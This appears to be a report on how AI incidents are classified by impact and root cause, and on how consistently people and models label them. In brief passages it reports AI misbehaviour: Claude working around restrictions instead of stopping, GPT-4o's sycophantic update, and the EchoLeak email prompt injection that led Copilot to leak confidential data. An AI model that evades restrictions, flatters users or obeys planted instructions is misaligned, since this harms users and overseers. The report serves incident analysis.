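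Individuals' own ratings also changed over time. When 59 participants scored two of the same weaknesses again nine months later, 68% gave at least one a different severity level. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 had changed, with roughly equal numbers going up and down. Wunder and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, in which 38% of assessments differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database.

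The 2023 figures probably overstate the usual disagreement, because the researchers deliberately chose questions and vulnerabilities that experts found troublesome. But they avoided testing the three questions about damage, partly because the answers depend so much on context. Participants commented 67 times that they lacked the context to answer those three, compared with 20 times for the three questions under study. Impact may therefore be even harder to score consistently than the parts of CVSS that did badly. (People have also shown low agreement on ODC's impact labels.)

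Some of the disagreement may be avoidable. Participants who used the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% had never read them. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. But better instructions won't help with assessors who start from the answer they want. One participant admitted arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the attack vector to force the score down to "low". An AI developer rating its own incident might be tempted to do the same, so the record should include who made each rating and on what evidence.

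### Does impact help to prevent a recurrence?

Developers arguably learn little from it. One fault can cause very different harms, as with the hospital's and the travel company's assistants, and different faults can cause the same harm. Anthropic described most of its October cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Their effects ranged from commands run on someone's server to access to data that normally costs money, so sorting them by victim or by harm would have hidden what they had in common. One change in training might reduce several of these behaviours.

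An organisation can also prevent harm without correcting the flaw. A hospital that knows its assistant can give dangerous doses can have a pharmacist check every dose, whether the error comes from lost instructions, an old reference or something nobody has found yet. Similarly, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. This protects outside websites from many kinds of misbehaviour, including kinds that Anthropic has not yet seen.

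Near misses are especially useful for this purpose because they show which safeguard worked, such as the spam filter in Philadelphia or the attentive nurse in the hospital. If a hospital finds that nurses caught most of its near misses, it learns that it depends heavily on nurses having time to check. Knowing who was harmed can also help identify the trigger. If most of the affected patients speak Portuguese, the developer should test the assistant in Portuguese.

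So the claim is mostly right about repairing the system but too strong about protecting people. Developers can't infer a flaw's type from its impact, but they can often use the impact to decide where to put a check that works before anyone knows the type.

### The hospital assistant's impact

No single person can complete the impact field for the hospital.

| Question | Answer | Who can supply it |
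|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Physical injury | The nurse |
| Actual severity in this conversation | None, because she caught the error | The nurse |
| Possible severity | Depends on the drug and the size of the error | A pharmacist |
| People exposed | Patients who asked about a dose late in a long conversation | The developer, from the logs |
| People harmed | Unknown until someone checks | The hospital |

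The last entry should not be "none", because the nurse knows about only one patient, and others may have read their instructions at home with nobody to correct them. In the developer's invented test, the assistant failed in 19 of 50 long English conversations. If the logs show that 300 patients asked for a dose in similar conversations, about 114 of them may have got a wrong answer. The hospital should start calling those patients immediately, even if the developer hasn't yet found the fault.

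## Root cause, or why the flaw was there

A root cause is the earlier decision, omission or condition that explains why a flaw was there. The hospital's flaw is of the type where the application discards instructions the model still needs. Its root cause is whatever led someone to write the application that way. The hospital can call its patients before anyone knows why the assistant gave wrong doses, but the developer has to find the root cause to avoid building the same flaw into its next product.

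Engineers often use "root cause" for what is really a type of flaw, such as a memory leak, without explaining why a programmer left the leak in or why testers missed it.

### Why root causes are hard to establish

Every cause has causes of its own. Suppose the programmer of the hospital application reused a routine written for casual chat because nobody had told her that some text had to stay in the conversation. Nobody told her because the company was short of money and employed no one who knew about medicines. Each of these facts helps explain why the flaw was there, and the lesson depends on where the investigator stops. A workable rule is to stop at the earliest cause that the records support and that the organisation could have changed. Two careful people could still apply that rule differently, so root cause remains partly a matter of opinion, which IBM wanted to avoid.

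Most failures also require several conditions at once. The harm here would not have occurred if a tester had tried a long conversation or if the reused routine had kept the dosing instructions, so calling either the missing test or the routine "the" root cause is a choice. It helps to ask instead why the flaw entered the product and, separately, why the checks before release missed it. The answers often involve different people and call for different changes.

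Outsiders rarely have the evidence to answer either question. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) tried to work around this by using GPT-5 to analyze incident reports, mostly news stories. They had it judge whether a system had shown a trait that workers didn't want for the task, such as being imaginative when they wanted it to be practical, and whether the incident would still have happened if the system had had the opposite trait. On this basis, they attribute about 83% of workplace incidents to such mismatches.

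Asking what would have happened otherwise is a sensible way to think about causes, but a model working from news reports can only guess the answer. The question is also too easy to answer, because almost any error would disappear if the system had been more "precise". To decide whether developers might be responsible, the researchers surveyed 197 developers about the traits they would prefer. They did not have the records of the people who built the systems.

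### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began returning users to the previous version on Monday. The rollback removed the flaw before anyone had established its cause.

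OpenAI first said, in a statement reposted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Days later, on 2 May, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated explanation. During this stage of training, reward signals rate a model's responses, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

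This explanation is plausible but unproven. To separate the effects of the changes, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model that each leave out one or more of them, then compare how sycophantic the versions are, and it doesn't report doing so. Its evidence about how the flaw got past testing is much firmer, because a company knows which checks it ran. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because its other evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

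| Field | Most reasonable entry | What a user could have reported |
|---|---|---|
| Type | A learned tendency to please the user at the expense of honest advice | Examples of flattering or reckless answers |
| Trigger | No special condition, though ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the behaviour worse | The conversation, and whether memory was on |
| Impact | Possible harm to mental health, emotional over-reliance, risky behaviour | Any harm the user suffered or saw |
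| Root cause: entry | Probably a combination of training changes that weakened the main reward signal | The date when the behaviour began |
| Root cause: escape | No evaluation for sycophancy, and a decision to launch despite testers' doubts | Nothing |

The update introduced the flaw, so it isn't the trigger, but its date would help the developer find the cause. A user who guessed that OpenAI had trained the model on thumbs-up ratings would have been partly right, but couldn't have shown that the ratings mattered more than the other changes.

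### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs made Claude's answers worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes them in enough detail to fill in most of the fields.

| Bug | Type | Trigger | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Faulty routing logic sent some requests to servers meant for much longer texts | A routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made misrouting far more common | Worse answers; 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went astray at first, 16% at the peak |
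| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips | A request that happened to reach those servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| Dropped tokens | A fault in a fast, approximate search for the most likely next token | Certain batch sizes and model configurations, once engineers had removed a workaround | Worse answers from Haiku 3.5 and probably some from two other models |

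The dropped tokens have the longest known history. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround because the system occasionally lost a token it should have chosen. In late August 2025 they rewrote that code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. Removing the workaround exposed that fault, so the removal was a trigger.

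An investigator could give the root cause as the compiler fault, the decision to remove the workaround, or the incomplete diagnosis in December. The compiler's maintainers can act on the first, and Anthropic can act on the other two, for example by requiring engineers to test what a workaround does before deleting it.

McAllister doesn't explain why the routing logic was faulty or why someone chose the wrong server setting, so the half of the root-cause field that covers how a flaw got in would be blank for those two bugs. He says more about why the bugs lasted. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, according to a passage quoted in Willison (2025). The company also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes,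 so when complaints rose on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected the traffic change made that day. Because these obstacles affected quite different types of bug, removing them could shorten many future incidents.

People drew different lessons from the same account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who noticed that unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically, seemed to be missing. He objected that Anthropic planned to rely more on evaluations instead. "Missing unit test" and "insensitive evaluation" are both reasonable explanations for why the compiler bug wasn't caught, but engineers would do different work to address each one.

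The evaluation problem recurred with the damaging changes of spring 2026. Anthropic acknowledged in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that neither its evaluations nor its own use of the product had at first reproduced what users were describing. The types of flaw had nothing in common with those of 2025, so a database sorted only by type would not connect the two episodes, but one that also recorded why each flaw escaped detection would.

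One flaw from that spring has an unusually clear root cause, a trade-off that Anthropic later considered wrong. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to reduce long delays, knowing that the model would do slightly worse on some tasks. It reversed the decision on 7 April after users objected.

Anthropic also directly tested whether missing context explained why the bug that kept deleting Claude's reasoning went undetected, which few investigations do. It gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again, this time with the other code needed for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 missed it even with that context, so missing context can't be the whole explanation.

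### What to ask the reporter

These cases support leaving root cause off the reporter's form and having the developer fill it in after an investigation. In 2025 some users accused Anthropic of deliberately making Claude worse to save money. The company denied it, as Willison describes, and its engineers found three bugs. A database based on those users' reports would have listed the cause as a cost-cutting policy. Outsiders can't easily check the company's explanation either, so the record should include who assigned the cause and on what evidence.

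The same users supplied useful evidence about symptoms. In its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credited detailed community reports with helping it isolate the first bugs. Knowing how each person reached the model could have helped. Misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service, and the corrupted output didn't affect other companies' platforms. Comparing complaints by platform would have pointed towards Anthropic's own servers rather than the model.

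Some reporters do know the cause. A researcher who has read an open-source application's code and its history of changes may understand a flaw better than the maintainer who receives the report. An optional box for a suspected cause, with space for evidence, would let her share what she knows. The developer could use the suspected cause as a lead, but nobody should count it in statistics until someone has confirmed it.

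Moving the field to the end of the process doesn't guarantee that anyone will fill it in. Once a rollback has stopped the complaints, a busy team has little reason to keep investigating. The field therefore needs separate values for "not investigated" and "investigated, cause unknown". If both appear as a blank, readers can't tell a developer that never looks for causes from one that looks hard and sometimes fails.

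### How existing frameworks record causes

People who classify incidents in the AI Incident Database work mostly from news stories, so they have to infer causes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a procedure for this called GMF (goals, methods and failures). An annotator first records what the system was for, such as translation, which the stories nearly always reveal. She then infers what technology the system used, drawing on earlier incidents with the same goal and her own expertise. From all of this she infers the likely technical failures. She marks each label "known" or "potential" and attaches the passages that support it.

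The first 41 incidents had an average of 3.78 failure causes each. Annotators marked 51% of all their labels, including those for goals and methods, as only "potential". Recording this uncertainty is GMF's best feature, because users can leave the guesses out of a count. Looking up earlier incidents is riskier, because if the first annotators blame translation errors on limited data, later ones will see those labels and may do the same. The database would then show a pattern that the annotators partly created. Having someone label a sample without seeing the earlier labels would show how large this effect is.

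GMF's list of failures also mixes types, behaviours and causes. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists "generalization failure", meaning that a model did badly on unfamiliar cases, as a known failure in 68 incidents. It lists "misinformation generation hazard", which describes what a system might produce, in 36. "Limited dataset" is closer to a root cause. It tops the list of potential failures with 26 incidents, which is unsurprising because outsiders seldom see a system's training data.

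Despite its name, MIT's causal taxonomy would not separate the hospital's wrong dose, the sycophantic update and Anthropic's three 2025 bugs by root cause. It has three fields: entity (whether a human or an AI system caused the harm), intent (whether the outcome was intentional) and timing (whether it came before or after deployment). All five cases would most naturally be classified as AI, unintentional and after deployment. Someone could argue for "human" in each case, because people wrote the routing logic and chose the reward signals, but all five would still get the same classification. The timing field records when the harm arises, so it would not show that OpenAI's flaw entered during training.

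The taxonomy therefore records the circumstances of a harm more than its causes. Those circumstances are useful for separating deliberate misuse from accidents, and a reporter can often supply them on the first day. But they give a developer almost no help in preventing the same flaw from recurring.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides causal factors into three groups and lists the records an investigator would need to identify the factors in each.

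| Factors | Examples | Records that help |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, learning methods, hidden instructions, the code around the model | Hidden instructions, change logs, logs from each component |
| Contextual | An ambiguous task, a tool that fails, a web page with planted instructions | The user's prompts, the material the agent read, tool versions and errors |
| Cognitive | Overlooking an input, misunderstanding it, choosing or carrying out an action badly | The model's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

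They use "cognitive" to mean observable errors in how an agent handles a task, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. They also caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

In this report's terms, contextual factors are mostly triggers, and cognitive errors describe the system's behaviour just before the harm. System factors include both flaw types and root causes. Recording all three groups is still useful because different people can act on them. If an agent sends private data to a stranger after reading a malicious web page, its developer can improve input filtering, and the company using it can block the page.

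Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential information. The researchers could establish from public sources that the email was a contextual factor and that Copilot's filters had failed to stop either the instructions or the leak. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. A developer would presumably train against those two errors differently. An investigator would need Microsoft's logs and any record of the model's reasoning to determine which error occurred.

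Developers may not keep such records for long. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. They recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an investigation begins. If the nurse's report arrived after the developer had deleted the logs, the developer could still reproduce the fault but couldn't confirm what had happened in that conversation.

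Ezell and colleagues' framework draws on the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use to classify causes at four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, supervision, and the influence of the organisation. The framework's main categories have no clear equivalent of supervision or organisational influence. OpenAI's decision to launch despite its testers' doubts would therefore be hard to place, although it is among the best-documented causes in the episode.

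### Causes of 156 incidents at Microsoft

A company that runs an AI service has internal records that outsiders lack. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) used postmortems, logs and dashboards to sort 156 incidents into four categories of root cause. These were all the high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs language models for customers. Failures of the inference engine accounted for about 60%, and infrastructure failures, such as faulty machines or too little computing capacity, for about 20%. The rest were model configuration failures, such as invalid weights, and operational failures, such as misconfigured alerts.

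These categories mainly show which part of the service failed. About 40% of the engine failures were timeouts, which are symptoms rather than root causes. Misconfigured alerts, by contrast, explain why nobody noticed a problem sooner.

When an incident had several contributing factors, the researchers chose the one that appeared first in the incident summary. For example, an incident summarized as "Requests timed out because the cluster lacked capacity" counts as an engine failure, but the same incident summarized as "A lack of capacity caused requests to time out" counts as an infrastructure failure. Two people classifying the same summary would agree either way, so the study's high agreement, a kappa of 0.89 on 31 incidents, doesn't rule out this effect of wording. An unknown part of the 60% may reflect how Microsoft's engineers write summaries.

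The categories were still useful to the people running the service. Ranganathan and colleagues report that the classification guided improvements, such as routing requests according to available capacity, and that these reduced the impact of incidents, though they describe the evidence as directional. Only about 28% of the incidents required a hotfix, an urgent change to the software. Engineers resolved many others by redirecting traffic or adding capacity, and for that it was often enough to know which part of the service had failed. Keeping memory leaks out of the next version of the engine would require knowing how the earlier ones got in.

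### A criticism from healthcare

Safety researchers in healthcare have criticised root cause analysis for reasons that also apply to AI. The name encourages investigators to look for one cause, and hindsight makes that cause look more obvious than it was. Investigations often end with weak remedies, such as a reminder to staff. Each report also tends to cover one event at one hospital, so other hospitals learn little from it.

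Within a week of releasing the sycophantic update, OpenAI attributed the problem to "too much focus on short-term feedback." That explanation is appealingly simple and may well be partly true, but it leaves out that an evaluation was missing and that testers were overruled, both of which OpenAI described a few days later.

Investigators can partly avoid having to find the one true cause of each flaw by using coarse categories and comparing many cases. Suppose that in 40 of 100 flaws, no test covered the condition that triggered the failure. If investigators misjudge this in a random tenth of cases, they will record about 42 instead of 40, and the developer will still see that its tests have a large gap. Investigators can also record several causes for each flaw, so they don't have to choose between a reused routine and a missing test.

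Comparing many cases doesn't correct errors that all point in the same direction. Investigators may prefer causes that are easy to fix, or that don't embarrass their managers. If they write "missing test" whenever the real problem was an unrealistic deadline, the total will be misleading even with a thousand cases. Aviation's four levels help somewhat, because an investigator who stops at the programmer has to leave the supervision and organisation parts of the form visibly empty. But the developer's own staff will usually fill in the form.

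### The hospital assistant's root cause

Suppose the developer looks through the project's history. She finds that a programmer copied the routine for shortening conversations from a general chat product, where deleting the oldest text first was harmless. The requirements for the hospital assistant mention doses but not which instructions the application must keep when it shortens a conversation. The longest test conversation had 12 messages, too few for the application to delete anything.

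| Candidate cause | Evidence | What the developer could change |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer copied an unsuitable routine | The code's history | Review of reused code |
| No requirement protected the dosing instructions | The requirements document | How the company writes requirements |
| No test was long enough | The test records | The test plan |
| The schedule was too tight | One colleague's recollection | Planning, if other evidence supports it |

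She should record the missing requirement as the reason the flaw entered and the short tests as the reason it went undetected. Copying the routine was reasonable given what the programmer knew, and another programmer could have made the same mistake in new code. The tight schedule may have contributed, but one person's memory isn't enough evidence to record it as a cause, so it belongs in the notes.

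The travel company's assistant has the same type of flaw but could have a different root cause. Perhaps its requirements included protecting the refund rules and a programmer overlooked that. The assistant with the out-of-date drug reference has a different type of flaw, but its developer may also have left something out of the requirements, namely who must update the reference and how often. If so, a better requirements review could have prevented both hospital flaws, even though their repairs have nothing in common.

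## Whether different people classify the same report alike

The developer of the hospital assistant recorded a missing requirement as the reason the flaw entered the product. A colleague with the same records might have chosen the copied routine, and the company's statistics would then depend on who filled in the form. To gauge how serious this problem is, researchers ask two or more people, called raters, to classify the same reports separately, then compare their answers.

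### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who sort 100 reports into types A and B will agree on some of them by luck, so counting how often they agree isn't enough to show that they classify reports alike.

| | Rater 2 chooses A | Rater 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Rater 1 chooses B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 70 reports, so their observed agreement is 0.70. Rater 1 chooses A for 60% of the reports and rater 2 for 50%. If both picked at random at those rates, they would both choose A for 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the reports and both choose B for 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so chance agreement is 0.50. Cohen's kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

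kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Raters who agree on seven reports in ten are therefore less than halfway from chance agreement to perfect agreement. *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications* (El Emam and Wieczorek, 1998) treats kappa values below 0.4 as inadequate, above 0.6 as good and above 0.75 as excellent. These thresholds are conventions and don't show whether the labels are good enough for a particular decision.

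Kappa can also be low when raters nearly always agree. Suppose each rater calls 95 of 100 reports accidental and 5 malicious, but they never pick the same report as malicious. They agree on 90 reports, slightly fewer than the 90.5 expected by chance, so kappa is about −0.05. The coders in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, had this problem with a field that had the same value in almost every record. The low score does reflect that such raters haven't shown they can agree on the rare cases. But a reader who saw only the kappa might think they disagreed about most reports, so a study should also publish the raw agreement and how common each value was.

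### Inspectors, students and outsiders

ODC works only if different people give the same defect the same type. Its inventors did not test this in 1992. El Emam and Wieczorek tested it at a German company that was developing a data-analysis program. The person who wrote each piece of code and one other person inspected it separately. Each gave every defect they found one of 11 types, adapted from ODC, before the two met to compare notes. Three inspectors formed two pairs, whose kappas were 0.66 and 0.82.

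Developers at the company said they sometimes had trouble telling "data" defects from "assignment" defects. When El Emam and Wieczorek merged the two types, the lower kappa rose to 0.73 and the higher one did not change. Merging types loses information, but the loss hardly matters if people would handle both types the same way.

The inspectors logged 605 defects, but kappa could be calculated only for the 140 that both inspectors in a pair had found. Those may have been the more obvious ones. In the pair with the higher kappa, about two thirds of the shared defects concerned documentation, which is presumably easy to recognise. El Emam and Wieczorek simulated how the inspectors would have labelled the defects they missed, based on how they labelled the ones they found, and kappa almost never fell to 0.6. The simulation can't show whether the inspectors would label harder defects the same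 way.

Falessi and Cantone (2006), in *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification*, ran a more controlled experiment with 112 second-year university students. After six hours of training, the students classified 24 defects, each planted in a separate short piece of code. Comments in the code showed the fix, which ODC requires classifiers to know. On average, 69% of the students chose the most popular of the six available types for a defect. About 97% of responses named exactly one type, so students seldom expressed doubt even when they disagreed with each other.

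Students agreed much more often when their training had included examples similar to the defect they were classifying. When it had included nothing similar, 54% of students chose the most popular type, and two students picked at random would disagree about 60% of the time. When it had included at least two similar examples, 89% chose the most popular type, and the disagreement rate fell to 17%. If two people guessing among six types would agree one time in six, these rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.28 and 0.80.

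Training may not explain all of this large difference. Falessi and Cantone varied the number of examples by defect, not by student, so the defects with more examples may also have been easier to classify. The most popular answer could also be wrong, and the researchers planned to ask IBM's experts for reference answers. Students often chose "algorithm" for what most of their classmates called a checking defect.

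Outsiders have agreed with each other much less. In *Classification of code updates* (Shape of Code, 2026), Derek Jones reanalyzed the work of five people who classified defects from two software projects using 13 ODC impact values. The 95% confidence interval for a version of kappa that allows more than two raters was 0.26 to 0.29 for 962 defects in Compendium and 0.28 to 0.33 for 675 defects in Mozilla. The intervals are narrow because there were many defects, but they describe only one group of five people. Jones assumes the raters had only the text of the reports, and he thinks some impact values require knowledge of the software that outsiders lack.

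He contrasts this with a study in which two people sorted 215 changes to early versions of Linux into four kinds, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.805. Of their 23 disagreements, 21 were about whether a change corrected a fault or made an improvement.

In *Using the ISO/IEC 9126 product quality model to classify defects*, Vetro’, Zazworka and colleagues (2012) studied how consistently people fill in a classification field similar to impact. Three master's students and three experienced engineers read defect reports from a company's web application and recorded which qualities of the software each defect harmed, such as reliability or usability. They could choose several qualities, and partly matching answers counted as partial agreement. Kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.21 to 0.61 for six broad qualities and from 0.13 to 0.49 for 22 narrower ones.

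### Field, training or access to the fix

These studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing their kappas can't isolate the reason for the gap.

| Study | Field | What raters had | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Emam and Wieczorek | Type, 11 values | The code, which one of each pair had written | Kappa 0.66 and 0.82 |
| Falessi and Cantone | Type, 6 values | The code and the fix | 69% chose the most popular answer |
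| Shape of Code | Impact, 13 values | Probably only the report | Kappa about 0.26 to 0.33 |
| Vetro’ and colleagues | Quality harmed, 6 values | The report, with any comments and screenshots | Kappa 0.21 to 0.61 |

The effect of training on agreement probably depends on the kind of training. Vetro’ and colleagues gave their raters longer guidelines halfway through, and agreement was, if anything, lower afterwards. All six raters said the additions were not very useful. General experience helped only a little, since the engineers agreed with one another more than the students did on the narrower qualities but not on the broad ones. Falessi and Cantone's students, by contrast, did well on defects that resembled worked examples. A scheme's designers should probably collect worked examples instead of lengthening the definitions.

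ODC's impact field may itself explain some of the gap, because people have to speculate somewhat about customers to fill it in, and its values can overlap. For example, a confusing installation guide could reasonably count under documentation, installability or usability. CVSS users often disagree about severity too.

But impact is sometimes the easier field to agree on. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, two coders independently labelled 150 of the incidents. Their agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. Accounts of AI incidents usually describe the harm, but few outsiders know what fault caused it.

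The best explanation for all of these results is that people agree when the record contains the information needed to classify the defect. The German inspectors had the code in front of them, and Falessi and Cantone's students had the fix. Engineers at Bosch, classifying their own company's defects, reached a kappa of 0.65. All six of Vetro’ and colleagues' raters said they would pay for more information about the defects, even though the developers who made the repairs had found the same reports sufficient. None of these studies ran a direct test, in which the same people would classify the same defects by type and by impact, first from the report and then with the fix.

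If this explanation is right, two strangers who read the nurse's report would probably agree that the danger was physical injury, but they would have to guess the type, and better definitions wouldn't help them much.

### Language models as raters

Most large collections of AI incidents now rely on language models for at least some of their labels, because people can't keep up with the volume. For example, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor used OpenAI's o3-mini to label the kind and severity of harm in each event. The monitor classifies an event as an incident or a hazard by taking the most common label among the news articles about it. So if two early articles describe a danger and a later one reports an injury, the event could still be classified as a hazard.

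*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, November 2026) reports unusually detailed results on agreement between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies, each labelled the same 252 incidents in which AI agents had caused harm or served an attacker. Both models received the same written guide and the same record of each incident. They agreed most on who, if anyone, had attacked the agent (kappa 0.88). They agreed least on whether reproducing the incident would require training a model (0.66) and whether a decision by the agent had caused the harm (0.65). Agreement on setting, root cause and harm fell in between.

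The two lowest scores came from yes/no questions, so a short list of values doesn't guarantee agreement. On each question, most incidents had the same answer, which tends to lower kappa, but it is also hard to judge whether an agent's choice caused a harm. Small disagreements also add up across fields, and the models differed on at least one field in 134 incidents, more than half. A third model, GPT-5.6-luna, voted on those, and an author decided 22 values on which all three models disagreed.

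Wang and colleagues then checked the finished labels in two ways. One author read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with every label for adversary and root cause. This would be stronger evidence if the author had chosen labels before seeing the models' answers. They also had GPT-5.6-luna label 72 incidents again without showing it the earlier labels. It matched them on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases (92%) and on root cause in 55 (76%). The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were almost the same, at 0.68 and 0.70, because only ten of the 72 incidents involved an attacker and a rater who always answered "no attacker" would have been right 86% of the time. GPT-5.6-luna had also helped to settle the original labels, so this was partly a test of whether it agreed with itself.

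A model can label the same text consistently and still disagree with another model. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), a study of advertising aimed at AI agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the same transcripts twice and gave the same answer in 99.5% of 16,000 decisions (kappa 0.98). It agreed with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite less often, 95.6% of the time (kappa 0.81), and Gemini assigned three of the labels less than half as often as Claude did. If a database switched from Claude to Gemini, those three categories could appear to shrink by more than half.

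Models can also agree more often than people do. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave three models and three people the same definitions for labelling harmful conversations, and the models were unanimous more often than the people in every category. Some of the people had wrongly treated the categories as mutually exclusive, a mistake that better training could prevent. But three models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between three independent experts.

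### Checking the models against people

A fairer test compares a model's labels with labels from people who haven't seen the model's. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) does this for two topics. Three people judged whether incidents matched a question about injuries involving self-driving vehicles, and four did the same for a question about chatbots and self-harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the same questions. The table gives average kappas.

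| Decision | Two people | Model and person |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: does the incident match the question? | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Vehicles: was the right group at risk? | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Vehicles: did the specified harm occur? | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Chatbots: does the incident match the question? | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Chatbots: was the right group at risk? | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: did the specified harm occur? | 0.87 | 0.83 |

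On the overall decision, Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. But it was much worse at recognising vehicle injuries, so a good overall score can hide poor performance on a single field. The averages come from very few pairs of raters, and Mengesha and colleagues suspect that one person who matched the model perfectly on the chatbot incidents may have seen its labels. The model is also old, and a current one might well do better.

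The model behind MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies the risks and lists the harms in each incident, and writes a short justification for each decision so that a person can trace mistakes. It rates severity using only that list of harms, because the tracker's designer found that commentary in news reports led to wrong ratings. This reduces the influence of a journalist's tone, but the model can't rate a harm it left off the list.

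In April 2025 the AI Incident Database published informal checks, which suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. On a five-level scale, a two-point error could mean that a minor harm is rated as severe. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared the model with a consensus of human experts on ten incidents, including at least one from each of seven kinds of risk.

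A note in MIT's *incident view* now describes the model's agreement with the experts as comparable to agreement between two independent experts. Ten incidents are too few to establish this, though it may be true. If a model matched the experts on eight of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of agreement would be about 44% to 97%. Agreeing as much as a second expert would is also a modest standard in fields where experts often disagree.

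Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, ran a much larger check on the incident data behind OWASP's 2026 ranking. Three models labeled the incidents, then a human reviewer judged 1,200 of them, recording an opinion from the text alone before seeing the models' votes. The models' precision, meaning the share of incidents under a label that belong there, was 93% for prompt injection but only 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses, which the models tended to confuse with data and model poisoning.

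Some of the confusion arises because the categories overlap. A deepfake video that spreads political lies is misinformation, a use of AI as a weapon and possibly a way around a safety filter, and Lambros and Wilson found that human reviewers also had trouble choosing between them. They checked precision only on security records, not on the 342 incidents from a database of AI harms. Misinformation ranked near the top of the incident data largely because of those unchecked records, so its rank is less certain than it looks.

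De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues compared a model's labels with two researchers' consensus on 100 sampled workplace incidents. The kappa was 0.76, lower than the agreement between the two researchers. The researchers were deciding whether they agreed with the model's answers, which may have made them more likely to accept borderline ones, so 0.76 could overstate the agreement.

### Why a perfect score may not carry over

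The highest kappas usually come from papers that introduce a new set of categories. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, sorts AI failures into six classes, including infrastructure, integration, and safety and compliance. Bajaj labelled the incidents, and a senior machine-learning engineer independently labelled 20 of them using only the class definitions and incident descriptions. The two agreed on all 20, for a kappa of 1.00.

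The 20 matches show that two specialists can apply the classes in the same way. But if the true rate of disagreement were 14%, 20 matches in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. The paper also discloses that the engineer had written one of the studies of AI failures that Bajaj builds on, so the two probably think about such failures in similar terms, while a hospital administrator or a journalist might think about them differently.

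The descriptions may have made the task easier as well. Bajaj wrote a simple program that looks for keywords in each incident's title and description, and it assigned the same class as Bajaj in 49 of 50 cases. Bajaj developed the keywords on those same incidents, so the result doesn't show how well the program would classify new ones. But it suggests the descriptions contain strong clues to the intended class, and a user's first message to a developer won't be as helpful.

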